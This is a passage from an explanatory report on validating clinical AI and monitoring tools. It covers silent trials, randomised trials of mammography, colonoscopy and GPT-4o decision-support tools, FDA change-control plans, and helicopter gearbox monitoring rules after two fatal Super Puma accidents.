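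Outside tests are still useful to a hospital that runs its own, though a bad result elsewhere is a much stronger reason to reject a tool than a good result is to trust it. The 2021 Michigan study was a local test for Michigan, which already had the model, but an outside test for every other hospital using it. The study gave those hospitals good reason to doubt a tool that many had probably never checked.

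Regular retraining may keep a model accurate as the patient population changes, but each retrained version needs a new test, as does an updated language model used in document review.

Hospitals can't rely on regulators to do this testing either. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that Abulibdeh and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices for clinical effectiveness. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), the nonprofit ECRI is looking for hospitals to help it develop a framework for evaluating AI devices already in use. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised hospitals that buy such devices to agree on a way to spot failures and to give someone the authority to switch a device off. Aviation has a formal version of this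 early monitoring, called controlled service introduction.

### A silent trial in Toronto

A silent trial tests a tool on current local patients without showing clinicians its output. At the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto, it is the second of three stages. Researchers first build a model and test it on past patients, then run the silent trial, and finally show the model's output to clinicians in a clinical study.

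*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model for infants with hydronephrosis went through the second stage. In this condition, a kidney swells because urine does not drain properly. Many cases clear up without treatment, but others need surgery. Doctors usually repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, and may add tests involving radiation, needles and catheters. The model estimates from an ultrasound scan whether a child will need surgery, which could spare some children those tests. On past patients, it had an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%.

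**Feeding in live data.** From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on images from each clinic visit. Ideally, the data reach the tool by the same route as in live use. Stored records can be misleading because they may be more complete than the data available at the time. A silent trial shows whether the inputs arrive and how late.

The doctors treated the children as usual, without seeing the predictions. This protected the children in case the model was bad, and kept the model from influencing the decisions that the team would later use to grade it.

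The team later compared the model's predictions with the surgeons' decisions about which children to operate on. Across 523 kidney scans from 150 children, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The model had flagged every scan, giving it a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so it could not have spared any child a test.

The new patients were younger than those in the training data, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. But when the team gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, the AUC rose only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85.

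The team had found this solution by trying several on the same scans, so it needed new scans to confirm that the solution worked. It added the first trial's data to the training data, retrained the model, and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans from 202 children. The model's AUC was 0.91.

**Choosing the cut-off.** The clinicians wanted a sensitivity of 90%, because missing an obstructed kidney would be especially harmful. The team set the cut-off on earlier data, and in the second trial it gave a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%. Only 75 of the 711 scans showed kidneys that needed surgery, so about one flag in five was correct. That may be acceptable if flagged children get the usual tests and the rest get fewer.

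**Checking subgroups.** The team compared results by sex, side of the swelling, ultrasound machine and postal code. Sensitivity was above 90% in every group where they could measure it. Kwong and colleagues report specificity above 50% in all groups, but their table gives 48% for left-sided swelling. The small size of some groups is a more serious problem. The model caught all the obstructed kidneys in girls, but there were only six such scans. A model that missed 39% of these cases would still have a 5% chance of catching all six. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes subgroup checks as a core requirement of ethics boards at this stage, but a check on so few cases can miss a serious weakness.

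**Deciding whether to go on.** Kwong and colleagues also found that an untrained user could get a prediction in under a minute. Of 44 families who answered a questionnaire, 68% supported using AI in their child's care. The team presents the results as grounds for a clinical trial. They give a target for sensitivity but no minimum specificity, so it is unclear what result would have made them stop.

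### Counting the alerts nobody saw

A silent trial also lets a hospital estimate how much work a tool would create. Mass General Brigham ran Epic's new sepsis model silently for about five and a half months in 2024, after training it on about 250,000 of its own earlier visits. Dutta and colleagues found that a cut-off of 9 gave the best balance between sensitivity and specificity. At that setting, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, half of them at least 3.4 hours ahead. It flagged 21% of all visits, and 11% of those flags were correct. By these figures, staff across the nine hospitals would have had to assess about 250 patients a day to find about 29 who developed sepsis.

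Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the new version's scores merely reflected what doctors already suspected. Its AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition held up when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, another blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Their conclusion that performance did not significantly degrade is therefore too generous.

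The number of false alerts for every true one depends on whether researchers score each hospital stay once or hour by hour. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine in Boston, where a sepsis prediction model was running silently without local training. When they judged each stay once, by its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

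The first method makes the model look more accurate because, for patients who developed sepsis, it used only the eight hours beforehand and ignored any earlier false alarms. But the counting method is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Judged score by score, the locally trained model had an AUC of 0.84 at Mass General Brigham and 0.75 to 0.86 at the four systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied. The lack of local training at Tufts and the way Tuttle and colleagues averaged results over time may also have contributed.

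Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts for several hours after the first. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53. They suspect that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been right. A hospital can test the tool with and without muting during a silent trial, before either setting affects a patient.

### What published trials leave out

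Researchers have no agreed way to run a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 met its criteria. Even the names and stated purposes of the trials varied widely.

Nearly all the articles reported technical measures such as AUC, sensitivity and positive predictive value. Far fewer described checking the tool's output against what had happened to patients in that clinic, and some checks were much more thorough than others. The articles also paid less attention to how people would use the tool and what patients and staff thought of it. Tikhomirov adds in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials focused on measures that were not clinically useful. The 75 articles may also give too favourable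 a picture, since a hospital that drops a bad tool has little reason to publish the result.

An international group called CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, was still developing guidance on silent trials in February 2026. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduced the project in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* and argued that hospitals don't use silent trials enough to check local fairness and involve patients. They also want trials to cover data security, how cut-offs are chosen and how the tool fits into daily work. McCradden, who leads the group, would like silent trials to become mandatory.

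### What hiding the output costs

A silent trial cannot show how clinicians would respond to the tool. They might ignore correct alerts or follow wrong ones, and 250 extra assessments a day might delay care for other patients. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent trial may suggest that a tool would save pathologists time, but cannot establish that it does. Dutta and colleagues warn that patients may not benefit even when silent results are good.

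The true outcome can also be hard to determine. At SickKids it was the decision to operate, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. A child who had not had surgery by the end of the trial might still need it later. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that tracks the one of interest, though the trial then depends on how closely the two are linked.

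In sepsis, treatment affects which patients are counted as having the condition. The Sepsis-3 definition, as researchers apply it to records, counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so it leaves out anyone whose sepsis went untreated. If doctors treat an infection early enough to prevent sepsis, a correct warning counts as a false alarm. Showing doctors the alerts adds to the problem, because an alert may prompt them to order the cultures and antibiotics that later make it count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts and could not switch them off.

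Hiding the output also withholds some correct warnings. At Mass General Brigham, the sepsis model's score reached the cut-off of 9 in about 4,800 visits before the patient met the definition of sepsis, and nobody treating those patients saw it. Withholding warnings is easier to defend while the hospital does not know whether the tool works than after the results are clearly good.

Silent trials are hardest for small hospitals. Kwong and colleagues list what a trial needs: enough patients, staff who understand AI, data storage and a senior clinician who can secure funding. Money can't fully make up for a lack of patients. Suppose a hospital admits 5,000 people a year and 3% develop sepsis. A three-month trial would include about 38 cases, so an estimated sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 percentage points. A full year would narrow that to about 8 points,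 but the vendor may have released a new version by then. Several small hospitals could pool their results, but the average could hide poor performance at one of them.

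## Randomised trials and limited pilots in live clinical use

A silent trial does not show how clinicians will respond to a tool or whether patients will benefit. A randomised trial in live use can show both, because it assigns the tool to patients or clinicians at random. The groups with and without the tool should then be otherwise alike, so if their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the tool is probably the reason.

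If a tool replaces a human reader, it may be enough for a trial to show that patients do no worse, because the hospital saves the reader's time. A tool that adds a second opinion should make patients better off, because it costs money and takes up attention.

### Replacing a reader: breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software called Transpara could take over much of the second radiologist's work. Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas.

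*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. After a few exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the standard group 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

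The researchers first checked that the new arrangement was not missing cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes this interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive. The detection rates in the table below come from a later analysis cited in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. The table's other figures come from Gommers and colleagues.

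| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. AI-supported reading would count as no worse if the results ruled out a rate more than 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it narrowly passed.

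ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as a reduction that AI achieved, which goes too far. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it does not by itself show that patients benefited. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, so it can rise when screening finds more cancers even if almost as many turn up later. By these figures, screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and others might never have harmed the patient. The expert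 panel leans towards a benefit because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Only longer follow-up can show how many of those women gained from an earlier diagnosis.

A buyer who looked only at past cases could have expected much more from the software. On stored mammograms from Norway, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers. In the trial, however, a top score only added a second radiologist, and the radiologists still had to see something worth following up, so the 45% figure does not show how many interval cancers the software could prevent.

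For a hospital that is short of radiologists, "no worse" may be good enough, since the expert panel puts the fall in reading workload at 44% and also cites a non-randomised study with a 34% reduction. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which one comparison added the software to two radiologists, who did not see its results. Scans above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had picked them. Three readers did better than two, but that comparison does not show whether the software could replace one of the radiologists.

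### Adding a second pair of eyes: polyps in England

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The GI Genius software highlights possible polyps on the video, but the doctor still examines the bowel as usual.

*Polyp detection with colonoscopy assisted by the GI Genius* (Seager, Sharp and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of the GI Genius software with 2,032 patients at 12 National Health Service hospitals. Just before each procedure, a computer assigned the patient to a colonoscopy with or without the software. Doctors found an average of 1.56 adenomas per procedure with the software and 1.21 without it, and they found at least one adenoma in 56.6% of patients with it and 48.4% without. Per 100 patients, that is about 35 more adenomas found but only about 8 more patients with at least one found, so many of the extra adenomas were probably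 in patients in whom doctors would have found one anyway.

The doctors knew which patients had the software, but the pathologists who examined the tissue did not, which makes biased counting a less likely explanation for the result. Medtronic, which sells the software, funded the trial. Adverse events were similar in the two groups, and independent reviewers attributed none to the software.

The trial did not measure cancer, which is what patients have colonoscopies to avoid. Seager and colleagues point out that higher polyp detection is associated with fewer later cancers and deaths. That is a good reason to expect some benefit, but the link may be weaker if the extra polyps the software finds are mostly small growths that would have stayed harmless. A comment in BJS Academy's *Polyp detection with colonoscopy assisted by the GI Genius* (2025) says the tool seems "a no-brainer" but asks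 whether it will prevent more cancers.

The result may not hold for every group of patients either. AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports no gain among people with this inherited condition, which greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. A different kind of study is needed to show whether doctors who get used to the software become worse at finding polyps without it.

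### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. Like GI Genius, a tool called AI Consult adds a check to their work. As an officer fills in the record, AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which looks for mistakes. The tool returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge, but the officer can then continue without changing anything.

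*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the introduction of an AI decision support tool at 15 of Penda's clinics. In early 2025, Penda randomly assigned half of its clinical officers to use the tool. The totals for the two groups add up to 39,579 visits, though the abstract gives 39,849. Outside physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it.

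At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered. The raters also judged care from the written record, which AI Consult prompts officers to improve, so an officer who writes down more will be rated higher even if the patient gets the same treatment. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

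A second randomised trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, followed almost immediately and used treatment failure as its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomised the 103 officers instead of the patients because officers could apply what they learned from the tool to later patients. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of family physicians who did not know which group each patient was in decided which cases qualified.

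Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The raw and adjusted results differ in direction because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At Pipeline, for example, the control group had 585 patients and the AI group 90, while at Zimmerman the AI group had 1,088 and the control group 401. Comparing officers within the same clinic is fairer, but a result that changes direction with the adjustment is weak evidence of benefit.

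The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only comments on notes. Their best estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rarer events such as hospital admissions and deaths.

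The tool's advice was much better than its effect on patients. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, followed part of it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 72% of cases, and a more accurate model would not by itself fix how officers respond.

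The tool clearly helps some patients. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, an officer credits it with prompting her to listen to an infant's heart. She heard a sign of a defect, which a specialist then confirmed. This story shows what the tool can do, but a hospital needs the trial to learn how often the tool helps like this and what else changes.

### How to build a pilot that can fail

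A hospital that cannot run a large trial can still run a pilot. Penda's first rollout had many features of a good one. Its staff had reviewed 100 random cases from an earlier version of the tool and found no harmful advice. They tested the new version themselves and then gave it to half the officers at each clinic. For the other half, the tool ran silently in what Penda called "shadow mode", which gave Penda a comparison group throughout the pilot.

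The choice of sites and patients affects what a pilot can show. Penda already audited its care and gave its officers regular feedback, so the tool may have had less to correct there than it would elsewhere. Starting with low-risk cases is sensible, and accounting firms do the same when they try audit tools on lower-risk clients first. Agweyu and colleagues left out patients who needed emergency care. But when few patients would come to harm anyway, a pilot reveals little about whether the tool makes harm more likely, so a tool that does well on easy cases should still be tested on hard ones.

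Someone also has to be able to switch the tool off. In the second Penda trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. Researchers had to report serious adverse events to the board within 48 hours. Someone still has to act on a board's recommendation, and a hospital should name that person before the pilot begins. If the decision is left to a committee that meets once a month, the tool may keep running for weeks after the first sign of trouble.

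The trial had no formal rule for stopping early on the basis of how well the tool worked, because officers made all the decisions. For a pilot, a simple numerical rule for harm is worth having. Suppose that 2% of patients normally have a serious problem, and the hospital will try the tool on 200 patients. It expects about four problems if the tool makes no difference. The hospital decides to stop as soon as it reaches nine. The chance of reaching nine among 200 independent patients depends on the true rate:

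| True rate of serious problems | Chance that the rule stops the pilot |
|---|---|
| 2% (the tool makes no difference) | 2% |
| 4% (the tool doubles the rate) | 41% |
| 6% (the tool triples the rate) | 85% |

The rule rarely stops a harmless tool and usually stops a disastrous one, but it would miss a doubling of harm more than half the time. A lower limit would stop more bad tools but also more harmless ones. The hospital should choose the limit before it sees any results, because people who have spent months on a project can usually find a reason not to count the ninth case.

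A pilot needs an end date for a similar reason. By that date, the hospital should have to expand the tool, change and retest it, or remove it. Otherwise staff may come to depend on a tool that nobody decided to keep, and it may then be hard to switch off, like Epic's sepsis alerts.

### Why satisfaction and saved time are not enough

Many of these precautions would be pointless if the pilot measured only whether staff liked the tool. In Penda's first study, every officer with AI Consult who answered the survey said it improved the care they gave, and 75% called the effect "substantial". But neither study found a significant difference in patient outcomes. In the second study, patients in both groups were equally satisfied, and the median visit took 11 minutes with or without the tool.

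Penda learned more by tracking how many visits ended with a red alert still unresolved. In the first month, officers who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer unresolved than officers who could not. Staff also watched officers at work and found that alerts often arrived too late because the system was slow. They fixed the delay, coached the officers and showed each one how they compared with their colleagues. The share of unresolved alerts then fell substantially.

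A weakness of this measure is that an officer can clear an alert by rewording the notes or following bad advice, as well as by improving the patient's care. Ranking officers by how many alerts they clear gives them a reason to do all three. A pilot that uses this measure should therefore also have someone review a sample of the cases in which officers changed their minds.

Time saved can mislead in the same way. MASAI could easily have achieved its 44% cut in reading work by having one radiologist read every scan and ignoring the missed cancers. The saving is meaningful because the trial also counted interval cancers.

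### Are trials too slow for AI?

MASAI enrolled its first patient in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. By then, the version of Transpara it tested, 1.7, was out of date. The second Penda trial enrolled its patients in under three months, but its results came out about a year later, when there were newer models than GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark" for this reason. If vendors replace their tools every few months, it is fair to ask how useful such results are.

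Much of the delay has little to do with randomisation. When a trial runs inside routine care, the patients are already coming in and the clinic already keeps most of the records, though Penda's researchers added phone calls on days 3 and 14. MASAI took longer mainly because interval cancers take up to two years to appear, and no trial design can speed that up. A clinic with a built-in shadow mode could randomise again whenever it changes the model, at little extra cost.

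Findings from an old trial can still apply to a new version, especially findings about how clinicians work with the software. Tests on past cases can then show whether the software has changed in a way that matters. On the Norwegian mammograms, Transpara 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% for version 2.1 and 45.0% for version 1.7. The update would send more of the detectable cancers to two radiologists, but there is little reason to expect it to prevent many more interval cancers than MASAI's version did. This reasoning is weaker for language models, because a new model may give different advice in a different tone, and clinicians may respond to it differently.

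US law tries to deal with updates by having the regulator approve them in advance. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, which Congress added in 2022, a manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to market a device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new submission. The device has to be safe and effective without those changes. The FDA may set performance requirements for the updated device and require the manufacturer to give notice if the device does not work as intended.

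The law also limits how far standards can drift. Many manufacturers get a device onto the US market by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. A competitor making that comparison must use the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one updated under the plan.

FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. A hospital would still want to test each update on its own patients.

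Few manufacturers have so far used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Some manufacturers may not need one, since minor changes do not require a new submission. Of the plans found, 74% described how the manufacturer would notify users of changes. Without such notice, a hospital may not know that it needs to test the tool again. Regulators elsewhere are also interested in the approach, and Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) describes new international guidance intended to bring their rules closer together.

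These plans suit a manufacturer that knows roughly what it will change. They fit less well when a product depends on another company's language model. Penda designed AI Consult so that it could easily switch to a different model, which is convenient but could leave the clinics with a tool that nobody has tested on patients. (Kenya's device regulator had decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.)

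In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the FDA's discussion paper proposes to base requirements on how serious the medical use is and how autonomously the device works. Manufacturers might have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is not even draft guidance. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October the FDA made draft guidance on generative AI one of its top priorities for the following 12 months.

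## Service evidence in aircraft maintenance: when a monitor may replace an inspection

Hospitals mostly decide for themselves how far to rely on a prediction tool, but an aviation company needs maintenance credit from the regulator before a monitoring system can take over part of an inspection. Operators have monitored helicopter gearboxes with such systems since about 1990, and two fatal accidents have shown what the monitors can miss.

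### How a vibration monitor works

A helicopter's engines spin much faster than its rotor, so the main gearbox has to slow the rotation down. In the final stage of the Super Puma's gearbox, eight "planet" gears circle a central gear inside a toothed ring. Damage to a rotating part often causes vibration at a predictable frequency. If the ring has a damaged tooth, all eight planets pass over it each time the rotor turns. At 268 turns a minute, the number of passes per second is

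8 × 268 / 60 ≈ 35.7

Software can therefore look for extra vibration at 35.7 hertz and its multiples.

*Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011), from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes one such system. Sensors on the gearbox record vibration during steady flight. For gears, the software averages the recording over many turns of the shaft, so vibration from other parts largely cancels out. It then calculates condition indicators, numbers that each relate to one part and one kind of damage. Staff usually download the data once a day. If an indicator has crossed its threshold, the ground software raises an alert and an engineer decides what to do.

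Bearings are harder to monitor than gears. Their vibration is weak, fades with distance and is not synchronized with the shaft, so averaging cannot separate it from noise. The bearings inside planet gears are especially difficult because they move around the gearbox while the sensor stays still. For these, engineers rely mainly on chip detectors, magnetic plugs that catch flakes of steel from the oil. A large enough flake closes an electrical circuit and triggers a warning. Mechanics also remove and inspect the plugs at set intervals.

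### Extra information, operating rules and credit

*CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance for large helicopters, divides the uses of vibration monitoring into three groups.

- **Supplementary information.** Other safeguards already protect against the failure, and the monitor is an extra. Its documentation must make clear that operators may not drop any maintenance task because of it.
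- **Support for an operating rule.** Some riskier kinds of flying, such as trips to oil platforms, require a monitor. It has to make early detection more likely, but the other safeguards stay in place.
- **Maintenance credit.** The safety of the helicopter now depends partly on the monitor. An operator might, for example, inspect a part every 100 flight hours instead of every 10.

Using a monitor only as a supplement has some of the advantages of a silent trial, because inspections go ahead whatever the monitor shows. If the monitor is given credit to replace an inspection, a fault it misses may stay in the aircraft for much longer.

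The industry has wanted credit from the beginning but has rarely obtained it. *Helicopter HUMS Maintenance Credit*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, traces the term to the first approvals of these systems on a "no hazard no credit" basis, which meant the regulator had checked that the equipment would not endanger the aircraft, but not that it worked. The article attributes the slow progress partly to fears that certifying the ground software would be too onerous. By 2015 the manufacturer Sikorsky had used monitoring data to extend the lives of rotor hubs, one hub at a time. When the 2024 guidance was still a proposal, an industry group reported that it still knew of no case in which anyone had used its procedure with a helicopter monitor certified for credit, according to meeting minutes on EASA's website.

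### Two gearboxes that failed almost without warning

On 1 April 2009, the gearbox of a Super Puma helicopter, G-REDL, broke apart on a flight from an oil platform to Aberdeen. A fatigue crack had broken one of the planet gears. The rotor came off about 20 seconds after the first cockpit warning, and everyone on board died.

Jarvis and Sleight found that the only earlier sign of the crack was a single flake of metal, which engineers discovered 36 flying hours before the crash. The engineers could have started looking a day sooner, on 24 March, when the system recorded 667 chip warnings, a number the investigators could not explain. But the ground software displayed no alerts because the memory card, which was probably full, had not closed down properly. The operator had seen this problem before but did not know its full consequences.

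Engineers saw new warnings on 25 March. They found nothing on the plug at first, then looked again and found the flake. They took it for silver or cadmium plating, which the manual described as unimportant. They phoned the manufacturer, whose specialist understood the particles to have come from a different part of the gearbox. Nobody opened the section where the flake had been, although the manual called for it. The engineers kept checking the plugs for the next 31 flying hours and found nothing more.

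The vibration data did not help either, because no relevant indicator had crossed its threshold. The software had been using the wrong speed ratios for some bearings, which made several indicators useless, but correct ratios might not have made a difference. After the accident, the manufacturer calculated extra indicators from the raw data and found two rising trends. Its experts said they would not have recommended any maintenance based on these trends. Jarvis and Sleight also report a review of other Super Pumas with flaking planet bearings, up to August 2010. It found that metal debris had exposed the problem in every case, with no change in vibration in any of them.

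The cockpit recorder picked up signs, too faint for the crew to hear, of damage to the ring gear about three and a half minutes before the first cockpit warning. The monitor had last measured the ring gear 33 minutes before that.

On 29 April 2016 a newer Super Puma, LN-OJF, lost its rotor near Turøy in Norway, killing all 13 people on board. A fatigue crack had again broken a planet gear. According to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident near Turøy, Øygarden Municipality, Hordaland County, Norway* (2018), the crack started at a tiny pit in the surface and grew underneath it, shedding few particles. The crew received no warning. The board concluded that the maintenance procedures and monitoring systems were unlikely to have detected the crack. Flight Safety Australia's *Planet gears implicated in Norway helicopter crash* adds that inspections had found no debris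 since the gearbox was installed.

Before the 2009 accident, the designers assumed that a failing planet gear would shed plenty of metal before it broke, but both accidents contradicted this. If a failure produces neither debris nor unusual vibration, a clean record from the monitor is no evidence that the gear is safe from it, however many hours the record covers. Checking more often with the same sensors would not help much. An operator would need a different kind of check, a stronger gear or an earlier replacement date.

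The manufacturer had decided that damage to the bearing surface of planet gears would not endanger the helicopter, so it did not routinely send rejected gears to its laboratory. One gear sent there in 2005 had a crack of the dangerous kind, which the laboratory overlooked. Operators had no reliable way to learn what workshops found in gearboxes removed after an alert, so they often could not tell whether the alert had been correct. In 2011 Jarvis and Sleight recommended that the manufacturer review its programme so that it fully understood the defects in rejected critical parts. Yet Accident Investigation Board Norway found that the manufacturer had not routinely examined such parts before the second accident. It also found that few of these planet gears had reached their intended operating life before they were rejected.

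A less serious case shows that manual inspections can find damage that an electrical warning misses. In April 2011, mechanics on another Super Puma, G-REDN, found three particles on a plug during a routine check. One was about 2 millimetres long, but a particle needed to be about 2.3 millimetres long to trigger the electrical warning. Workshop staff opened the gearbox and found a planet gear with five damaged patches. If the operator had relied on the electrical warning alone, the gear would have stayed in service.

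### What a manufacturer has to prove

The 2024 guidance is meant to deal with such weaknesses before a monitor gets credit. The manufacturer first specifies the part, the type of failure, the damage that comes before it and the maintenance task that would change.

How reliable a monitoring system must be depends on how bad an undetected failure would be. If a failure could destroy the helicopter and nothing else protects against it, the system may break down unnoticed no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The manufacturer can relax that limit to once in 10 million hours by keeping an independent check, such as a manual inspection, or by showing that the initial damage is rare. For a failure one step less severe, EASA gives an example in which the limit is once in 100,000 hours if there is one remaining chance to catch the damage by other means, and once in 10,000 if there are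 two or more.

If a monitor replaces an inspection, the manufacturer can no longer count that inspection as an independent check. The more maintenance the monitor is meant to replace, the better it has to be.

These targets apply to breakdowns such as the memory card problem on G-REDL. A monitor that works perfectly can still be unable to sense the damage, so the manufacturer has to prove its detection performance separately.

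**Whether the warning comes early enough.** The time from when the damage becomes clearly detectable to when the aircraft becomes unsafe is the prognostic interval. It has to be at least three times the longest permitted gap between data reviews:

prognostic interval ≥ 3 × maximum review interval

The guidance describes a review every 15 flight hours as good practice. With reviews that often, the damage must be detectable at least 45 hours before it becomes dangerous. The manufacturer has to use the shortest interval it expects, not the average. On G-REDL, the flake appeared 36 hours before the crash. Even if the gear had begun to vibrate detectably at that point, staff would have had to review the data at least every 12 hours.

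Three reviews are much better than one only if they do not all fail for the same reason. If each review independently catches 90% of faults, only 1 fault in 1,000 gets past all three. But when the sensor is in the wrong place, the third review is as likely to miss the fault as the first.

The guidance uses a threshold and a worst-case spread of readings from a damaged part to illustrate whether an indicator separates good parts from bad. Suppose those readings follow a normal distribution with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 5 would miss about 0.6% of them. Raising it to 8 would cut false alarms but miss about 16%. The manufacturer has to allow for differences in helicopters, flying conditions and recent maintenance, any of which could shift the readings.

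**Direct evidence.** For credit, theory and experience with similar systems are not enough. The manufacturer also needs results from helicopters in service, from trials on a helicopter or from tests on parts that engineers have deliberately damaged. If it has no established method for deciding how many results it needs, it can start from these numbers:

| Worst result of an undetected failure | Complex case, standard margin | Complex case with extra margin, or simple case with standard margin | Simple case, extra margin |
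|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Hazardous | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Major | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A case counts as simple if the signals are clear and well understood and the longest time to failure in comparable tests is no more than ten times the shortest. The extra margin can mean, for example, six data reviews before the danger point instead of three. The manufacturer can move one column to the right if an independent check could catch the damage by itself. The required number of tests applies separately to how the damage develops and how well the monitor detects it, so a catastrophic, complex case could need 14 tests in total.

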